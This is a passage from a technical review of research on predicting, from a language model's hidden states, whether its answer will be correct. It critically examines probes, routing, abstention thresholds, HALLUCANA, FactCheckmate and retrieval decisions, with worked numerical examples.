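Before reasoning began, the hidden states beat BERT every time, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 points, so the problem's text alone is enough to make most of the same predictions. More surprisingly, reading the first nine-tenths of the solution added little. Perhaps the classifiers mostly detected how hard a problem was, which is as clear at the start as near the end. The algebra problems are multiple-choice, and for Mistral most of the improvement came in the final tenth, where the model normally states its choice.

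Afzal and colleagues also limited every solution to 512 tokens, and Llama's Olympiad solutions averaged 402. A solution cut off at the limit has no final answer, so a classifier could score well by predicting which solutions would be long.

The same limit affects *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025), which reports an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Four tokens can contain almost none of the solution, so this is close to a pre-hoc result. But 566 of the 1,500 solutions reached the 512-token limit. David also drew half the problems from the two easiest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and half from the two hardest. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy half and 32.1% of the hard half, so a classifier that knew only which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of 0.77. David's probe scored 0.77 within the easy half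 and 0.72 within the hard half, so it detected more than which half a problem came from.

Signals learned from one set of mathematics problems can carry over to another. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the most common of five sampled answers would be right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, probes trained and tested on the same set had an AUROC of 0.846 on MATH and 0.767 on GSM8K. A probe trained on MATH had 0.720 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K had 0.794 on MATH. Transfer was much worse for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to write long chains of thought. Its probes had 0.739 on MATH and 0.640 on GSM8K when trained on the same set, but 0.589 and 0.515 when trained on the other.

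### Difficulty for people and for models

A problem that most people find hard may be easy for a particular model. Lugoloobi and colleagues separated how hard problems are for people from how hard they are for a model, using American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems that had difficulty scores from item response theory. This method works somewhat like chess ratings, ranking each problem by which students solved it.

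One set of probes was trained to predict the students' difficulty score and another to predict the model's own success rate, both from hidden states before generation. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for how long it reasons. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual values, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation.

| Model | Difficulty for students | Model's own success rate |
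|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Probes predicted difficulty for students, which is question-side information, more accurately than they predicted the model's own performance.

The declining figures for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret because its accuracy on these problems also changed, rising from 60.3% to 83.7% as it reasoned for longer. With only five answers per problem, many problems at the high setting probably tied at five out of five, which left fewer differences in success rate to predict. The correlation could therefore fall even if the hidden states were just as informative.

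At every setting, the probe trained on the model's results predicted the model's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did. However, there was no comparison with another model's hidden states, so some of this advantage could reflect what is hard for language models in general.

GPT-OSS also wrote longer chains of thought on problems that students found hard, including those it usually solved. Length alone therefore does not indicate that the model will fail.

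### Longer reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict. Averaged over three sets of problems, their linear probe's AUROC for GPT-OSS fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high one. The separate results are much less uniform. (The average leaves out AMC, and AIME is a harder American contest.)

| Problems | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
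| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

On MATH, the signal didn't weaken. The largest drop was on AIME, which has only 30 problems. The model solved 28 of them at the high setting, so the probe's AUROC of 0.375 depends on two wrong answers. It ranked 21 of the 56 pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem correctly. A small neural network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K at the high setting. Its average of 0.76 appears to recover the lost signal, but that average includes a score of 0.858 on AIME, which depends on the same two errors.

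The AMC result is stronger evidence of a decline, because it comes from 2,975 test problems. Longer reasoning might let the model solve problems that looked too hard from the prompt, so that the remaining errors depend more on what happens during the reasoning. But if so, a decline should also have appeared on MATH, and it didn't.

### Routing problems between models

A pre-hoc prediction can save money if it identifies problems that a cheap model will solve. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and the three settings of GPT-OSS. Their router sends each problem to the option with the highest value of

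$$\hat p_i - \lambda c_i$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability that option $i$ succeeds, $c_i$ is its average cost rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on cost. Suppose a cheap option has a 0.7 chance of success at a cost of 0.1, and an expensive one has a 0.9 chance at a cost of 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their values are 0.69 and 0.80, so the router picks the expensive option. With $\lambda = 0.4$, they are 0.66 and 0.50, so it picks the cheap one.

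On the 5,000 MATH test problems, always using GPT-OSS at the high setting gave 92.0% accuracy for $40.00. The router reached 92.1% for $12.56, a saving of 69%, including the cost of reading each prompt with every model. Always using the medium setting gave 91.4% for $11.78, so the router gained 0.7 points over that simple policy at a slightly higher cost. With perfect predictions, the router would have reached 95.7% for $6.44, so better probes could still greatly improve accuracy and cost.

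On GSM8K, the router spent $0.47 to reach 94.5% accuracy, while the best single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reached the same accuracy for $0.43. On AIME, the router matched the high setting's 93.3% for $1.13 instead of $1.74, but this test again had only 30 problems. These figures come from trying many values of $\lambda$ on the test problems, whereas a user would have to choose one in advance.

### Predicting whether code will work

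Programs are easier to grade than factual answers because a computer can run them against tests. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model passed the tests on its first attempt for 40.1% of the tasks. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted these results with an AUROC of 0.881.

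Longer task descriptions tend to mean harder tasks, and the number of prompt tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. More flexible classifiers given only the length did no better. To remove its influence from the hidden states, Di Cicco fitted a straight line relating each of their 2,560 numbers to prompt length, then subtracted the fitted value:

$$\tilde h_k = h_k - (a_k + b_k n)$$

Here $h_k$ is the $k$th number in the hidden state, $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are constants fitted on the training tasks. After this adjustment, the probe still scored 0.842.

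Di Cicco split the tasks at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, chose the layer and the probe's settings using only the training part, and repeated the process 50 times. Each task contributed one attempt, so no task could appear in both parts of a split. The reported margin of ±0.008 describes variation between splits of the same 444 tasks, so it probably understates the uncertainty about new tasks.

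Length is also a weak stand-in for difficulty. LiveCodeBench labels tasks as easy, medium or hard, but Di Cicco didn't test a predictor based on those labels or on the topic. That omission may matter, given the results of Lugoloobi and colleagues. For two Qwen coding models on LiveCodeBench, their classifier using only word frequencies in the task description had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.84, compared with 0.91 and 0.90 for linear probes. Both methods predicted whether any of five attempts would pass, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Di Cicco's, but they suggest that much of a probe's performance on programming tasks can be achieved from the wording alone.

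Di Cicco let the model revise its code up to four times after seeing the error messages, but it fixed only 20 of the 266 programs that had failed. Most failures therefore seem to come from tasks beyond the model's ability rather than bad luck on one attempt, which makes them easier to predict from the prompt.

### The question's answer and the fate of one attempt

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* comes closest to separating how hard a question is from whether a particular attempt is failing. Its main task is a set of short logic puzzles whose answers are true, false or unknown. The model attempted each puzzle four times with random sampling. A pre-hoc classifier must give all four attempts the same score, but after 48 tokens of reasoning the model's hidden states can differ between attempts.

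The hidden state at the last prompt token added little to predictions based on puzzle difficulty. On 1,164 puzzles, adding it to a predictor that used features such as prompt length and the number of proof steps raised AUROC by 0.026 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.058). After the model had written 48 tokens, its hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.683, almost the same as the 0.681 from those features combined with the probabilities of the written tokens. Using all three together gave 0.734, but chance could still explain the increase.

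The study also applied a different probe, trained to predict which option the model would eventually choose, to 155 attempts at an earlier set of puzzles. In each attempt, the model had not yet stated an answer and later gave a wrong one. The probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's eventual choice 17.4% of the time. Guessing among three options would score about 33% on each.

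In the rodeo question, this would be like finding "Idaho" in the hidden states of a reply that ends with "Texas". The probe seems to have detected the correct answer rather than whether the model would give it. If a model can have the right answer early and still finish with a wrong one, finding the right answer in its hidden states doesn't guarantee a correct reply.

The probe's training data could explain part of this. About 88% of the model's readable answers were correct, so most of the probe's training labels were correct options. Training therefore strongly favored learning signs of the correct answer and provided few examples for learning signs of a particular mistake. A second test was consistent with this explanation. When two attempts at the same puzzle ended in different options, the probe matched each attempt to its own option only 54% of the time, about as often as guessing would.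 A probe trained on more errors might still find the wrong option in the hidden states.

In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the study's correctness probe did score the right attempt higher 74% of the time. Differences in puzzle difficulty can't explain this, since both attempts had the same question. The signal was strongest when the wrong attempt would state its answer sooner, which suggests that the probe was detecting when the model moved too quickly towards a conclusion. A simple classifier based on the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%, so the signal was already present in the text. On GSM8K, the same kind of comparison gave 53%, too close to chance to show whether the probe could tell right attempts from wrong ones.

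## Acting on the prediction by abstaining, routing, steering or looking ahead

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and declining to answer is worth 0. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p) \cdot 3 = 4p - 3$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75, so the system should decline every question below that threshold. If the penalty for an error is $c$ points, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$. In a quiz game with no penalty for errors, the system should always answer, while in a medical service that sets the penalty at 19 points, it should answer only when $p$ is above 0.95.

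### Calibration and false alarms

The rule compares a probability with a fixed number, so it can fail even if the classifier ranks questions well. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.80 for a group of questions that the model gets right only 60% of the time. The system answers them all and averages 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points per question, when declining would have scored 0. If the classifier instead outputs 0.70 for questions that the model gets right 90% of the time, the system declines them and gives up an expected 0.6 points on each.

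AUROC reveals neither mistake. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they could answer a question and measured the probability of "Yes" before the models generated any text. On TriviaQA, with a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, the probability at the last layer and token had an AUROC of 0.649. Averaging the probability over layers and tokens gave 0.641, so the two methods ranked questions about equally well. But the mean gap between confidence and accuracy was 5.4 percentage points for the last layer and token, and 17.0 when averaging over layers and tokens.

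A system can try many cutoffs on graded questions and keep the one that earns the most points, which avoids the need for probabilities. The chosen cutoff works only if later questions resemble the graded ones. For example, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took a cutoff from trivia questions, and for one model it sorted questions about cities no better than guessing.

A false alarm loses the 1 point that a correct answer would have earned. The number of false alarms depends on how often the model is right. In a test on medical questions with Llama 3.1 8B, Alnuhait and colleagues' detector flagged 672 of 1,177 wrong answers and only 9 of 185 right ones. Almost 99% of the flags were justified, but 86% of all the answers were wrong. If a model got 900 of 1,000 questions right, the same detection rates would produce about 57 justified flags and 44 false alarms. With a penalty of 3 points per error,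 declining the flagged questions would avoid 171 points in penalties and give up 44, which is still worthwhile. With a penalty of half a point, it would avoid only about 29 points and still give up 44.

### HALLUCANA's algorithm

HALLUCANA, which Li and colleagues first posted in December 2024, can decline a question before the model starts and can also redirect the model as it writes. It works as follows:

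1. A classifier reads the last prompt token's hidden state and scores the coming answer. If the score is below a threshold $\tau_0$, the system declines.
2. Otherwise, the model begins to write. Before each token, the system computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$, which is low when one token is nearly certain and high when several are plausible. If the entropy is low, the model continues as usual.
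3. If the entropy is high, the system takes the three most probable tokens and extends each one greedily into a branch of up to eight tokens, stopping early if the sentence ends.
4. A second classifier reads the hidden state at the end of each branch and scores the statement's factuality. The system discards any branch that scores below a threshold $\tau_x$.
5. For each remaining branch, the system multiplies the first token's probability $P$ by the classifier's score $C$ raised to a power $\alpha$. It writes the first token of the branch with the highest $P \times C^{\alpha}$. If it has discarded all three branches, it writes a full stop.

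By default, the classifier in step 1 uses the familiarity labels described earlier, and the one in step 4 uses accuracy labels.

Li and colleagues illustrate the entropy test with the sentence "King Charles was born in the Buckingham Palace". At "Buckingham", the model could have named many other places, so the system should look ahead there. After "Buckingham", the word "Palace" is almost certain, so there is little to decide. They don't treat high entropy in itself as a sign of error, because a model may also be uncertain about which true thing to mention next.

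In an example step with invented numbers, the model has written "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and the next-token probabilities are 0.5 for "Chicago", 0.3 for "Honolulu", 0.1 for "Boston" and 0.1 for one other token. The entropy is about 1.17, using natural logarithms, compared with 0.10 for a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The example assumes that the entropy is high enough to trigger the lookahead, that $\tau_x$ is 0.2 and that $\alpha$ is 1.

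| Branch begins with | Probability $P$ | Classifier score $C$ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Honolulu | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Boston | 0.1 | 0.1 | discarded |

The system writes "Honolulu", although greedy decoding would have written "Chicago". With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the scores would be 0.27 for Honolulu and 0.32 for Chicago, so the system would wrongly write "Chicago". Li and colleagues don't report the value of $\alpha$ they used. The correction also depends on the classifier scoring Honolulu well above Chicago, and Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that errors based on a familiar association are the hardest to detect.

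When Li and colleagues removed the entropy test and looked ahead at every step, the share of prompts answered fell from 48.6% to 16.4% on their development set of 183 people. Each lookahead gives the classifier another chance to reject a good continuation. When they kept the entropy test but removed the veto, FActScore fell from 33.7% to 25.3%, because the combined score can't help when all three branches are false.

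The entropy test may not work on every model. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that the average entropy per token was close to zero in small models, whether their answers were right or wrong. A low average can still include a token with high entropy, but a model with low entropy at every token would never trigger the lookahead.

### How much of the improvement comes from refusing

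In the main test, Falcon-7b-instruct wrote biographies of 500 people. Li and colleagues averaged each method's FActScore over the prompts it answered, counting replies of fewer than 16 words as refusals. They measured computation as tokens processed per fact in the final text, counting each input token as half an output token.

| Method | Prompts answered | FActScore | Facts per biography | Tokens per fact |
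|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 25.4% | 15.2 | 7.8 |
| Lowest token probability, after writing | 69.1% | 29.7% | 14.4 | 12.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, after writing | 66.9% | 32.6% | 15.3 | 298.5 |
| HALLUCANA, pre-hoc score only | 71.7% | 30.3% | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| HALLUCANA, lookahead only | 75.4% | 30.9% | 14.0 | 51.6 |
| HALLUCANA, full system | 56.3% | 36.0% | 14.4 | 47.1 |

The pre-hoc score's gain of 4.9 points comes entirely from refusing to write some biographies, because it doesn't change the text of the others. The averages imply that the 28.3% of biographies it prevented would have had a mean FActScore of about 13%. The score was useful for choosing which biographies to refuse, but about 70% of the facts in the remaining ones were still unsupported.

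It is harder to tell how much the full system improves the text, because it refused 43.7% of the prompts, while the lookahead alone refused 24.6%. A fair comparison would raise the threshold of the pre-hoc score until only 56.3% of the prompts were answered, and check whether the FActScore was still below 36.0%. Li and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Their headline claim that HALLUCANA improves generation quality by up to 2.5 times uses a quality index of their own, on which greedy decoding scores 0.68 and the full system 1.69. FActScore itself rose by a factor of only 1.4. The index is

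$$\text{GQI} = \frac{\sum_d (F_d - 0.2)\, n_d}{N\sqrt{r}}$$

Here $F_d$ is the FActScore of biography $d$, $n_d$ is its number of facts, $N$ is the number of prompts and $r$ is the share answered. The square root favours methods that refuse. Without it, the improvement would be a factor of 1.9.

The 0.2 works like the threshold in the abstention rule. Each supported fact adds 0.8 to the sum and each unsupported one subtracts 0.2, a quarter as much. If an unsupported fact subtracted three times as much as a supported one added, every method in the table would have a negative total, and the best policy would be to write no biographies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the index reflects their view of what makes a response valuable and may not suit every application.

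The number of facts per prompt, counting refused prompts, can also be calculated from the published values. Greedy decoding produced about 3.7 supported facts and 11.5 unsupported ones. The pre-hoc score alone reduced these to 3.2 and 7.7, and the full HALLUCANA system reduced them to 2.9 and 5.2. The full system therefore removed more than half of the false or unsupported material, but it also gave readers about a fifth fewer supported facts.

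SelfCheckGPT, which needs several extra samples of each biography, ranked biographies somewhat better than the pre-hoc score on the development set (52.6 compared with 48.1 on the scale described earlier). In the main test, it left about the same number of supported facts and slightly fewer unsupported ones. But it used 298.5 tokens per fact, nearly 38 times the pre-hoc score's 7.9.

That comparison leaves out the compute used for preparation. Identifying the names and dates in Falcon's training text, which the familiarity labels require, took about 6,000 GPU-hours, while training the classifiers took 15 minutes on one GPU. Accuracy labels avoid nearly all of this computation, and the pre-hoc classifier trained on them did only slightly worse. Another post-hoc method, which needs much less compute than SelfCheckGPT, refuses biographies that contain a very improbable token. It gave a FActScore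 of 29.7%, only 0.6 points below the pre-hoc score, while answering slightly fewer prompts.

The lookahead's benefit was less clear on a second model, Flan-UL2, which writes shorter biographies. Using the pre-hoc score alone raised FActScore from 21.6% to 29.0%, with 57.3% of prompts answered. The full system reached 32.1% but answered only 46.1% of prompts, and its quality index was slightly lower (0.59 compared with 0.61).

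### Steering the model before it writes

Another option is to change the hidden state that predicts an error. FactCheckmate, whose detector appeared in the comparison of judgements before and after generation, adds a vector to the last prompt token's hidden state at one layer:

$$\tilde h = h + g(h)$$

The function $g$ is a three-layer network. The system applies it once, before the first answer token, if the detector puts the probability that the answer will be factual at 0.3 or less. The altered state affects the first token directly and later tokens through attention.

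To train $g$, Alnuhait and colleagues ran each question through the model together with the model's own answer and took the hidden state $h$ at the end. They then chose a target $h^*$. If the answer was right, the target was $h$ itself, so the network learned to add nothing. If the answer was wrong, the target was the hidden state after the same question followed by the reference answer. In the rodeo example, $h$ would come after "Texas" and $h^*$ after "Idaho". Training minimizes the squared distance between the adjusted state and the target:

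$$\lVert h + g(h) - h^* \rVert^2$$

The network therefore learns from hidden states that follow an answer, but it has to work on one that precedes any answer, without the reference answer. If a hidden state is compatible with several targets, minimizing squared distance moves $g$'s output towards their average. That might help a model use a fact it has already partly recalled, but it can't reliably supply a fact the model never learned.

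A second version of $g$ produces a random vector instead of a fixed one. The system draws up to 30 such vectors and keeps the one that gives the highest predicted chance of a factual answer.

In the main test, GPT-4o compared answers to Natural Questions with and without the intervention. Averaged over the versions of $g$, the win rate was 34.4 percentage points higher for answers with the intervention. This gap doesn't measure how many answers were correct, although the paper's abstract describes the outputs as "34.4% more factual". Answers with the intervention also did better on medical questions.

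GPT-4o received no reference answers. Its instructions stated that it had access to Google Search, though the paper doesn't describe connecting it to a search tool. The instructions also told it to prefer an answer that expressed uncertainty over a wrong one. In one published example, the original model named the wrong actor as Angela's father in the television series *Boy Meets World*. The altered model answered "(Unknown)", and GPT-4o chose that answer. This may be better for a user, but it is a form of abstention. The paper doesn't report how many of the wins came from abstaining.

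Alnuhait and colleagues switched to grading answers with GPT-4o because exact matching with reference answers missed the partial improvements they saw in early experiments. This suggests that the intervention often changed a wrong answer without making it fully right. GPT-4o's grades agreed with the researchers' own judgements with a Cohen's kappa of 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

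A stronger test would count correct answers and refusals separately and include a random vector of the same length as a control. In an additional experiment, they sampled answers without any intervention and used the detector to choose among them. This helped in some cases and did worse than ordinary sampling in others, so the detector's score alone is not a dependable guide to better answers.

The intervention increased running time by an average of only 1.2% across three Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

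### Routing doubtful questions

If a stronger model is available, the choice is no longer between answering and scoring 0. Suppose the stronger model is right with probability $r$, and using it costs $k$ points. Its expected value under the same scoring is $4r - 3 - k$. The original model should answer only if its own expected value is higher, which means

$$p > r - \frac{k}{4}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $k = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.85. A good, cheap alternative makes it worth routing some questions that the original model should answer if the only other option were to abstain. But $r$ also varies between questions, and questions that a small model gets wrong are often hard for a large one too. In the mathematics tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, a router that estimated each model's chance of success barely improved on always using one well-chosen setting.

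Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed a router in *DRIFT*, which was first posted in January 2026 as *HALT*. While the default model starts to answer, a small network predicts the risk of a false answer from the question's hidden states at a middle layer. If the predicted risk is low, the user gets the answer without extra delay. If it is high, the system passes the question to a stronger model, a search system or a slower reasoning process. The researchers estimate that this decision takes less time than generating one token.

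The network was trained on answers that GPT-4o had graded against references. Given only the question, it reached an AUROC of 0.796 to 0.873 on three sets of open-ended questions, across Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Adding the answer raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.07 in all twelve combinations of model and question set, which also covered a multiple-choice exam. These figures use the best layer for each combination, so they may be slightly too high. With one fixed layer and different questions for training and testing, the question-only network still scored between 0.72 and 0.88 in most cases.

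Bhatnagar and colleagues also calculated how accurate Qwen2.5-7B would be on TriviaQA if it declined to answer the most doubtful questions. The last column applies the scoring from the start of this section to 100 questions.

| Share answered | Accuracy on answered questions | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.7% | 42.8 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 53.1 |
| 60% | 95.6% | 49.4 |
| 40% | 97.7% | 36.3 |

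In this table, accuracy keeps rising as the system declines more questions, but points peak when it answers 80% of the questions. The first 20 questions it declines have an accuracy of about 62%, below the 75% threshold. The next 20 have an accuracy of about 80%, so declining them loses points.

The table illustrates the trade-off, but its accuracies are doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Qwen2.5-7B gets only 56.7% of its TriviaQA questions right. If that figure is correct, even a perfect probe could reach no more than 71% accuracy while answering 80% of the questions. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

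The published experiments test only the probe, not the complete router. They don't measure how often the stronger system corrects an answer or how much the extra calls cost, so they don't show that DRIFT produces savings. Bhatnagar and colleagues also say that their method can't detect logical errors or systematic errors that a model learned from incorrect training data. A router would leave these errors uncorrected whenever the original model appeared confident.

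### Deciding when to retrieve

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, takes time and makes the prompt longer. A pre-hoc score could limit it to questions the model probably can't answer alone. Chen and colleagues tested this with a score that requires no training, a weighted average of the "Yes" probabilities across layers and tokens. Using the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model on TriviaQA, they found a threshold that reduced running time without lowering performance, compared with always retrieving.

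The score's AUROC for that model and question set was only 0.647. A weak score can still be useful for deciding when to search, because a false alarm only causes an unnecessary search, provided the documents don't mislead the model. A false alarm is worse when the system abstains, because the user loses an answer the model could have given.

A system may be able to decide when to retrieve without examining the language model. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) used 27 features from outside the model, including the type of question and the popularity of the people or things it mentions. Answer quality was comparable to that of other methods for deciding when to retrieve, with much less computation. A probe could rely on the same features, which weakens the claim that it detects a model's self-knowledge. For deciding when to search, using these features directly is an alternative to a probe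 that requires little computation.

Predicting that a model will fail is also not the same as predicting that documents will help. The search may return nothing relevant, or a misleading passage may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, therefore predicted the difference that retrieval makes:

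$$\text{gain} = \log\frac{Q_{\text{with}} + \epsilon}{Q_{\text{without}} + \epsilon}$$

$Q_{\text{with}}$ and $Q_{\text{without}}$ are the quality of the answer with and without the retrieved passages, measured against a reference. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The gain is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, if the passages raise quality from 0.3 to 0.9, and about −1.1 if they lower it from 0.9 to 0.3. For Falcon3-10B, the gain was negative on more than 30% of HotpotQA questions.

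The predictor runs the model twice without generating an answer, once on the question alone and once with five passages added. It estimates answer quality from the final hidden state of each run, then computes the gain from adding the passages. The original weights stay frozen, but training adjusts small add-on weights that change the hidden states, so the predictor isn't a probe on an unmodified model.

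Dado and colleagues trained the predictor on 24,000 questions from each of three collections and tested it on 3,600 others from each. Across two models and two search methods, its predictions had correlations of 0.35 to 0.61 with the actual gain. A smaller language model had correlations of 0.12 to 0.50 when given only the text of the question and passages, and 0.45 to 0.89 when also given both finished answers. Simple measures computed before the search, such as the rarity of the question's words, had correlations close to zero.

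In their experiments, using these predictions to choose between the two modes gave better answers than using retrieved passages for every question. The hidden-state predictor needs the passages as input, so the system still has to search first, but the predictor can keep a misleading passage out of the final prompt and avoid the need to generate two answers.
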